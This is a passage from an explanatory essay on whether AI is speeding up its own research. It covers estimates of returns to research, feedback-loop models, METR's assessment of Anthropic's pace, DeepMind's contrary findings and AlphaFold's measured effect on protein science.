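Progress can be fast even as it fades. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is only 0.7, but the first doubling takes a month because so many AI researchers are at work. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If AGI is only a few doublings away, the initial speed can matter more than whether *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 24 months with an *r* of 1.2 and 44 months with an *r* of 0.8. If the first takes three months, five take 22 months even with an *r* of 0.8.

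### Where the estimates of r come from

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published such estimates for several fields in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Eth and Davidson list Epoch's central values:

| Field | r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
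| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much practice a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI. The uncertainty range for its *r* is 0.8 to 2.4, so even here the loop could fade. They also roughly estimate an *r* of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year.

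They make three more adjustments to reach their own estimate for AI. They raise *r* by up to a factor of two because some improvements, such as making a model think faster, multiply the gains from better training, and by perhaps another factor of two because new abilities make AI more useful beyond any saving in computing. They then lower the resulting range of about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical data come from years when researchers had more computing power every year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of the lowered range, and about 70% as long at the top.

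The last and most important adjustment is for limited computing power. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes a wide split among experts over whether this limit would block the loop. Suppose that research depends equally on labour and experiment compute, as in the Cobb-Douglas function from the last section, and that both grew at the same rate in the past. If only labour grows from now on, the return halves, from 1.4 to 0.7 for image recognition. But better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments they can run, the return goes back to 1.4. The historical estimates can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the number of chips never stayed fixed.

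Past growth in computing power may have hidden diminishing returns in another way. Eth and Davidson point out that researchers with more chips could look for algorithms that work only at a scale nobody had tried before. Each new scale may have brought its own easy discoveries, and researchers with a fixed number of chips would have no new scales to try.

The measure of effort is weak too. Epoch used the number of image recognition researchers as a stand-in for research effort, which ignores changes in their average ability. A headcount would be even more misleading for recent years, because AI now does part of the work. If AI's contribution isn't counted, human effort appears to produce more than it does, and *r* comes out too high.

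### A condition that applies before full automation

Eth and Davidson's calculation starts when AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also applies while people do part of it. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is again *r*, but effort now includes experiment compute and AI labour as well as staff. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

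They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Across past models, a doubling of training compute was associated with about 4.5 more points on the index, which is an elasticity of 6.5 if each point stands for a fixed percentage rise in capability. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points.

With *r* at 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes further progress so much harder that research effort must also double to keep up the pace. For the loop to sustain itself, 4.5 index points must therefore be enough to double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per point. (With compounding it is nearer 17%.)

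To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, short of the 100% required. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

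This result is much less secure than the two percentages make it look. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. Staff also reported the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Replacing one or two inputs with other published values changes the answer a great deal:

| Inputs | Strength of the loop (above 1 sustains itself) |
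| --- | --- |
| As Cunningham and colleagues have them | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10 times a year | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows 5 times a year | 0.38 |
| AI makes workers 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in METR's survey | 0.14–0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with an exponent of 0.55 | 0.31 |
| The same, and efficiency grows 10 times a year | 0.65 |

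The yearly efficiency rates are all estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At the highest rate, the loop is already self-sustaining if the staff's fourfold estimate is right and applies to research as a whole. The estimate probably doesn't apply that broadly, because faster researchers still need experiments. Correcting for that brings the loop's feedback back below 1, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

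The 9% is also an average over the whole period, but the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose steadily from zero at the first of the 16 points to about 18% at the last, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would already be over the threshold. If research as a whole became only 2.1 times as productive, as in the table's labour-only case, the same pattern would end at about 10%.

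The missing number, the response of research effort to capability, can also be estimated from spending. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, it equals AI's share of research spending multiplied by a factor for how much the quality of AI workers matters relative to their number. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that implies a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. For the response to reach 0.15, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so a figure from 2025 would be far too low.

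That growth also increases research effort, because many more agents are running. If effort grows faster than before but efficiency does not grow faster, the return to research is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues kept the return at 1 partly because the estimate of threefold efficiency growth dates from 2024, before this spending became large.

The assumption that better algorithms improve models exactly as extra chips do is also doubtful, because algorithms seem to have improved faster for very large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (1.5 times). In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until a company had a larger computer to run them on, so a loop running on a fixed number of chips would stall. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept growing. With a fixed number of chips, they would have a reason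 to look for other kinds.

The condition can also fail if AI labour runs out of useful things to do. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1% gain, but the returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but if they are typical, running twice as many copies of the same model adds much less than twice the research, and the doubling times in the first table are too short.

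The main new evidence since September is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Anthropic commissioned (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Even at face value, a doubled pace doesn't mean the loop sustains itself. Cotra inferred from the doubling that researchers must be working about ten times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, that would make research as a whole about 3.2 times as productive. If the gain came over the same 16 points, it would be 7.5% per point, still about half the threshold. But if Redwood Research was right to put the speed-up of Anthropic's staff at only 1.55 times in April, much of the gain must have come recently, and the return on the latest points would be well above the average.

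### How long each round takes

An improvement speeds up research only after a company has trained a new model, tested it and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to the model. The central quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one round of development to the next if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

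The fraction χ depends on the company as much as on the AI. Suppose *a* is 2 and σ is 1. If the company realizes 60% of the possible gain, *R* is 1.2. If the agents then produce more code than people can review and the fraction falls to 40%, *R* drops to 0.8, even though the AI model is the same. People can stay in the process without lowering χ if they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently.

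In Burtsev's basic model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress without changing *R*, because it speeds up the feedback and the depletion of easy ideas equally. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks like ordinary progress, so a slow start is also weak evidence that no such loop exists.

The length of a development cycle, τ, limits how fast the loop can amplify a gain. However quickly the research goes, the rate cannot exceed

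ln(R)/τ

If *R* is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an initial gain takes at least ten months to double. With three-month cycles, it takes about five months. Adding researchers cannot do the same, because the new model still has to be trained and tested.

*R* also falls as the easy ideas run out. Burtsev's reference case puts today's AI at 0 on a scale of capability, AGI at 0.5 and the limit of the present approach at 1, and σ rises from 2 today as progress approaches the limit. If the realised gain χ*a* stays at 3, *R* starts at 1.5 but drops to 1 a third of the way along the scale, so the self-sustaining phase ends before AGI. The loop would have to start with an *R* of 2 to sustain itself until AGI. Burtsev chose the positions on the scale for illustration, but the loop could well stop sustaining itself before AGI, and it would still have saved some of the time.

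Companies also learn from each other. Suppose that two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and that each gives the other gains worth another 0.4. Neither loop sustains itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate for one company can therefore miss acceleration in the industry. Secrecy reduces how much companies learn from each other. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic withheld METR's most useful evidence because it might help competitors develop similar techniques.

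*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) goes further on delay, concluding that growth can be faster than exponential for a long time but can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the loop rapidly shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example with an *r* of 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months. If training a model and putting it to use also takes three months, the AI doing the research is by then one doubling out of date, and the shrinking doubling times in the table are no longer realistic.

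Eth and Davidson argued that training time would delay rapid acceleration rather than prevent it. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, for instance, a company can use a factor of three to finish in a third of the time and the remaining factor of ten to build a better model. Companies would have a strong reason to shorten training once models went out of date within weeks. But any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable, and checking a new model may not get faster at the same rate.

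### The sceptics' case

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists the main arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in AI ability should speed up research less than the last, continued progress takes exponentially more chips and money, and there was no sign of acceleration.

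Naam's estimate that the loop has to be 5 to 10 times as strong puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. With Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs, that implies AI made research as a whole only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 index points. That was a reasonable view in September, and Redwood Research's April guess for Anthropic comes to about 1.3 for research as a whole. Naam can therefore largely agree with Cunningham and colleagues on how the loop works and still differ from them several-fold on its strength, depending on how much each trusts researchers' reports of their own output.

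The argument about resources is sound, but it also means AI could help a great deal without any visible acceleration. If *r* is 1 and efficiency triples each year, research effort has to triple each year too. A company that can only double its staff and chips each year needs AI to supply the remaining factor of 1.5 just to keep the old pace. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also describes, found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than before. Every model in this section already includes diminishing returns of this kind, which stop the acceleration only if they outweigh the effort that better AI adds.

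The best reply to Naam is that the loop's strength is changing quickly. METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks after Naam's article, contradicts the claim that nothing had sped up, at least at one company. Smith cautions that METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own index of capability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in an essay that Smith quotes, that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. Patel says that in both fields, persistence and knowledge of neighbouring subjects turn up many easy discoveries, and AI can practise on problems with checkable answers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but concedes that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The comparison with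 mathematics is most convincing for the parts of AI research that are quick to check, since testing a new way to train a large model may require months of training.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this would require very fast growth for a long time, an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. The evidence we have suggests otherwise, because ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical resources run short. Intelligence may also grow far more slowly than the inputs to it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. Thorstad also thinks that philosophers have not made up for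 the lack of evidence. David Chalmers's well-known argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, which is the point in dispute.

Each doubling of computing adds about the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as it does to playing strength in chess. These steady gains are enough for research to accelerate if each point raises research productivity by a large enough percentage. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the feedback loop doesn't depend on the scale used for capability, because changing the scale raises one factor and lowers another by the same amount. The quantity to measure is therefore how much more research gets done, whatever the shape of the intelligence curve.

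Thorstad's demand for evidence is hardest to meet for claims about machines far beyond human ability, because growth would have to continue through many doublings in conditions nobody has observed. Reaching AGI earlier requires much less sustained growth. If AGI is five doublings of software efficiency away, the feedback loop has to stay strong only for those five, and it could fade afterwards without changing when AGI arrives.

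## Whether AI progress has in fact sped up

If AI is making research much faster, models should be improving faster than they used to. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but a month earlier Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own research.

### How to look for a change of pace

The usual method is to plot scores on a capability index against the models' release dates. An analyst fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores used to rise 15 points a year and now rise 29, models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

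A few models are not enough to establish a slope. Suppose chance typically moves each score by two points in either direction. Six models spread evenly over a year then give the slope to within about 5 points a year, but three models spread over three months give it only to within about 22, which is more than the difference between the old pace and the new one.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. On the company's own index, Mythos amounted to about six months of progress in roughly two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell what that meant, but considered a fluke, a company catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute more likely than a feedback loop.

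A single large model can make progress appear to speed up for a while. Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 10. The index gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual pace, and 15 again the next year. Only later models can show whether the yearly gain has changed or the index just made a one-time jump.

The apparent size of a speed-up also depends on the dates chosen for the comparison. Analysts who date the change after seeing the data tend to pick a date that makes it look large, and a slow stretch just before that date exaggerates it further. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates an earlier speed-up to the beginning of 2024, so a baseline that includes 2023 would make today's progress look more unusual than one that starts in 2024.

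The size of a point on an AI capability index depends on how the analyst builds the index. An index combines benchmarks by estimating how hard their tasks are, and different assumptions about difficulty change the gaps between the same models. Stretching the top of the scale can make steady progress look like acceleration without changing the order of the models.

On Epoch's index, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 points, so a gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to effective compute growing tenfold a year, and a gain of 29 points to about 87-fold. If training compute itself grows 3.3 times a year in both cases, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 26-fold a year instead of threefold. Progress that is "twice as fast" in points therefore requires much more than a doubling of the growth in efficiency. A company could test directly whether this has happened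 by measuring how much less compute it now needs to reach a fixed score.

### Other causes of a faster trend

Companies have been buying more chips and hiring more researchers for years, and the old trend already includes the effect of that growth. These inputs can explain a faster trend only if they started growing faster than before.

Ordinary spending could moderately accelerate AI progress without any help from AI, though it probably wouldn't double the pace. In an invented example, a company's research staff used to grow 1.5-fold a year and now doubles, while its experiment compute used to triple each year and now grows fivefold. By Redwood Research's formula, its research effort used to double each year and now triples, so algorithmic research eventually goes about 1.5 times as fast. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, capabilities improve nearly 1.4 times as fast as before.

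New training methods can also change the pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth in task length since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable fraction of companies' compute. A company can get ten times as much reinforcement learning from a fixed compute budget by raising its share from 5% to 50%, but another tenfold increase would require a larger budget.

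Companies may also tune their models to the benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than ability at other work. Testing old and new models on tasks written after all of them had finished training would reveal this. Saturated tests instead understate progress, because a model that already solves nearly every task cannot show a large improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

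Some measurement errors matter less for a trend than for a single score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task difficulty could still distort the trend. For instance, if METR used more skilled people to time the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short.

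### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had far better data than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

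The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR dated each model by the day most employees could start using it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. METR did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. News reports tended to omit that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

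The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa notes, the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A very small acceleration therefore can't be ruled out from the index alone.

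When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing it with them would be misleading. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

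The unreleased models are some evidence against the objection that Mythos was a one-off jump. Mowshowitz says that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but not the unreleased ones. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope may both have occurred. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. With a jump allowed at Mythos, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. It was 1.69 times the old one when the new trend started ten weeks later, to give Mythos time to affect research. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled.

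METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but steady growth can still produce a jump in scores. Todd infers from Mythos's price that it was about five times as large as earlier models. If its training compute was also five times as large, that alone would add about ten points on Epoch's scale. Training compute usually grows 3.3 times a year, so a fivefold increase every 16 months would be on trend.

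| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
| --- | --- |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. The main public evidence for AI's role comes from interviews. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

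Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one named it as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a different explanation that did not involve AI, which Anthropic redacted.

Even if METR is right about the 80%, AI has not made Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as they would have without it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and AI made progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates and for Tadepalli's lower share of 44%, which credits part of the gain to extra experiment compute:

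| Measured change of pace | Speed-up from AI, 80% share | Speed-up from AI, 44% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| 1.9 | 1.61 | 1.26 |
| 2.9 | 2.10 | 1.41 |

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk but not most of its best evidence, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

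Publishing Anthropic's hidden evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. The evidence probably supports a real acceleration, since most of the METR staff who saw it settled on a figure near the index's main estimate, even though the index alone allows much lower figures.

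### Anthropic's own threshold

In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as without AI.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself. SiliconANGLE reports that the company believed it was still below this threshold but was less confident than before. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that its best tests of how well AI does research tasks had saturated. Anthropic was also already using a stronger model internally, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos.

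METR had criticised the previous risk report, from February, partly because it thought the report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also had doubts about the August report. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

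METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks Anthropic already has.

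Part of the disagreement may come from different baselines. Benzinga's wording compares research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR's headline compares progress with its past pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the gain, progress is 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

The threshold also sets a stricter baseline than METR's. Anthropic has to compare today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, whereas METR used the average over 19 months that included a slow stretch. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on both its current pace and the baseline it chooses.

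### The evidence against a speed-up

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research "end-to-end", and that people remain involved even though AI is automating some parts of the process.

People's continued involvement is weaker evidence against a speed-up than the finding about the whole process. A person is still involved whether a code change that used to take a programmer a day still takes a day or now takes two minutes of guidance. Their involvement is also consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude writes most of the company's merged code, because people can guide the work without writing the lines themselves.

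In an interview with the Financial Times published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug new models, and did not claim that the process runs without people.

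The two statements can both be true. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, AI can be a major source of progress and still only maintain the old pace. The later Gemini 4 models may also have benefited more than Argon did. But Argon was one of the four models, and Google's October report on it found no significant acceleration of the research. The release of four models in five weeks doesn't settle whether research sped up, since a company can release several versions of the same underlying work.

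Public records of algorithmic research support the October finding. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, found clear changes of pace in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. It found no appreciable acceleration in speed records for training two small systems, NanoGPT and an image classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset, even though language models had contributed to both. METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle, because AI had been improving solutions to many optimisation problems at little cost. These records come from small programs that people have already optimised heavily, so they are weak evidence about research at a company with unreleased models and huge amounts of compute. But they suggest that access to good public models is not enough to speed up every kind of algorithmic research.

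### Whether the companies really differ

Anthropic may really have sped up more than Google, perhaps because it had stronger models to use internally or because its researchers spent more of their time on work those models could take over. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers is also roughly what we would expect if Anthropic had sped up and most others had not.

Differences in measurement could produce the same pattern. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top of its range. If AI has recently improved most at coding, Anthropic's index will show more acceleration than a broader measure would. Anthropic also had more catching up to do, and a company that catches up with the leaders improves faster than usual while doing so, even if the best models in the industry keep to their old trend.

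Nearly all of this evidence would fit with progress having become 1.5 to 2 times as fast at Anthropic and having changed little at Google up to October. It would be harder to reconcile with a similar acceleration across the whole industry. Forecasters should therefore not apply METR's figure for Anthropic to every company, or assume that all of the gain came from AI.

### Data that would settle it

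The companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing each model's scores on the separate benchmarks and the date most staff could use it. Outsiders could then rebuild the index under different assumptions about difficulty and put Anthropic's and Google's models on one scale. An independent tester would also need to run old and new models from both companies on fresh tasks to find out how much each company has tuned its models to existing benchmarks.

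To identify the cause, outsiders would need yearly figures for training compute, experiment compute and research staff, going back to at least 2023. The figures for experiment compute are the most important, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli quotes a researcher interviewed by METR who no longer feels limited by code, only by ideas and compute.

Later scores will also help show whether progress has sped up. If the old pace was 15 points a year, Anthropic's index should rise about 29 points by October 2027 under METR's main estimate, but only 21 under the estimate for all developers. Six new models would be enough to distinguish the two if each score is accurate to about two points and the index has enough difficult tasks left to measure them. Publishing both predictions now would stop anyone from choosing a convenient starting date later.

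A company could publish one number each year without revealing its methods: the training compute it needs to match the previous year's best model, as a fraction of what that model needed. With training compute still growing 3.3 times a year, Anthropic's fraction should be about a third if its research is going at its old pace and about one twenty-sixth if its capabilities are improving 1.9 times as fast.

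## What AI has contributed to other sciences

AI also speeds up research in other fields, where outsiders can check the evidence more easily because biologists and mathematicians publish most of their results, while AI companies keep many of theirs secret. Biology had a natural experiment in 2021, when an AI system made one slow step of protein research almost free. Economists have since measured what happened to the rest of the field.

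Reports of AI discoveries cover very different achievements. A ladder with four rungs makes them easier to compare:

1. A prediction: AI has proposed something, such as a molecule, a crystal or a proof, that nobody has checked.
2. A confirmed result: an experiment, a trial or a proof check has shown that the proposal is right.
3. A result others use: people outside the project build on it.
4. A faster field: the field as a whole reaches its goals sooner than it would have without AI.

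Announcements usually describe the first or second rung. Only the fourth rung gives a speed-up factor for a whole science, and measuring that factor takes years of data and a way to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### AlphaFold and the rest of protein research

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Researchers have published roughly 130,000 distinct structures in about fifty years.

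AlphaFold 2, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It came close to experimental accuracy in late 2020. Researchers got access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021 and later to more than 200 million. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that 218,000 articles use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods.

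Hill and Stein found no sign that AlphaFold's predictions had replaced experiments. After 2021, scientists kept publishing experimental structures at the same rate or slightly faster, and they were starting new projects as well as finishing old ones. One reason is that the predictions are imperfect. In a comparison that Hill and Stein cite, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know its shape when a drug is attached. Some researchers may also prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

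AlphaFold made it easier to determine protein shapes by experiment. In the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. By the end of the period studied, when no similar protein had a known shape, researchers started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

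Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report what looks like a much larger effect. Researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures than a baseline of other structural biology. Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, had support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the methods and analysis. The field's total output could still be nearly flat. If AlphaFold users produce a fifth of all new structures, and 47% more than they otherwise would have, the total is only about 7% higher. AlphaFold may also not account for the whole difference, since Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use it.

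AlphaFold has had a far smaller effect on the number of papers published than on the number of structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson find that its users publish 2.5% more papers. Yu, in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found no change in the number of papers the structural biologists published, but a 10% rise in citations to their new projects. A forecaster could therefore use a speed-up factor of 1.5 based on structures, 1.03 based on Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's figure for papers, or 1 based on Yu's.

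Hill and Stein also studied research that uses protein structures. They compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which a prediction added little, with proteins that had none. After AlphaFold, research on the second group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the first, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. In an example from Kellogg Insight, scientists studying zebrafish reproduction had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure. With a prediction, they could study what the protein does instead of waiting for another laboratory. But these percentages measure a shift of attention towards neglected proteins, which could occur with no increase in research overall.

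Hill and Stein found no rise up to 2024 in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, measured by tests of whether potential drugs attach to them, although their estimate is imprecise. This is probably because researchers must know what a protein does, and whether it matters in a disease, before it makes sense to look for a drug against it. AlphaFold predicts the protein's structure, but people still have to find out the rest in cells and animals. AlphaFold has changed what protein researchers study, but there is only weak evidence that it has put the whole field on the fourth rung.

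### A drug, some designed proteins and a disputed discovery

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Researchers then tested it in animals, healthy volunteers and patients. It took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate, the company's researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

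The next trial, a Phase 2a study, had 71 patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. That group had only 18 patients, and according to AJMC, a medical news site, 17 took the placebo. Such small groups can differ by chance, so rentosertib has not fully reached the second rung. The Phase 3 trial, which began dosing patients in September 2026, is meant to settle whether the drug works.

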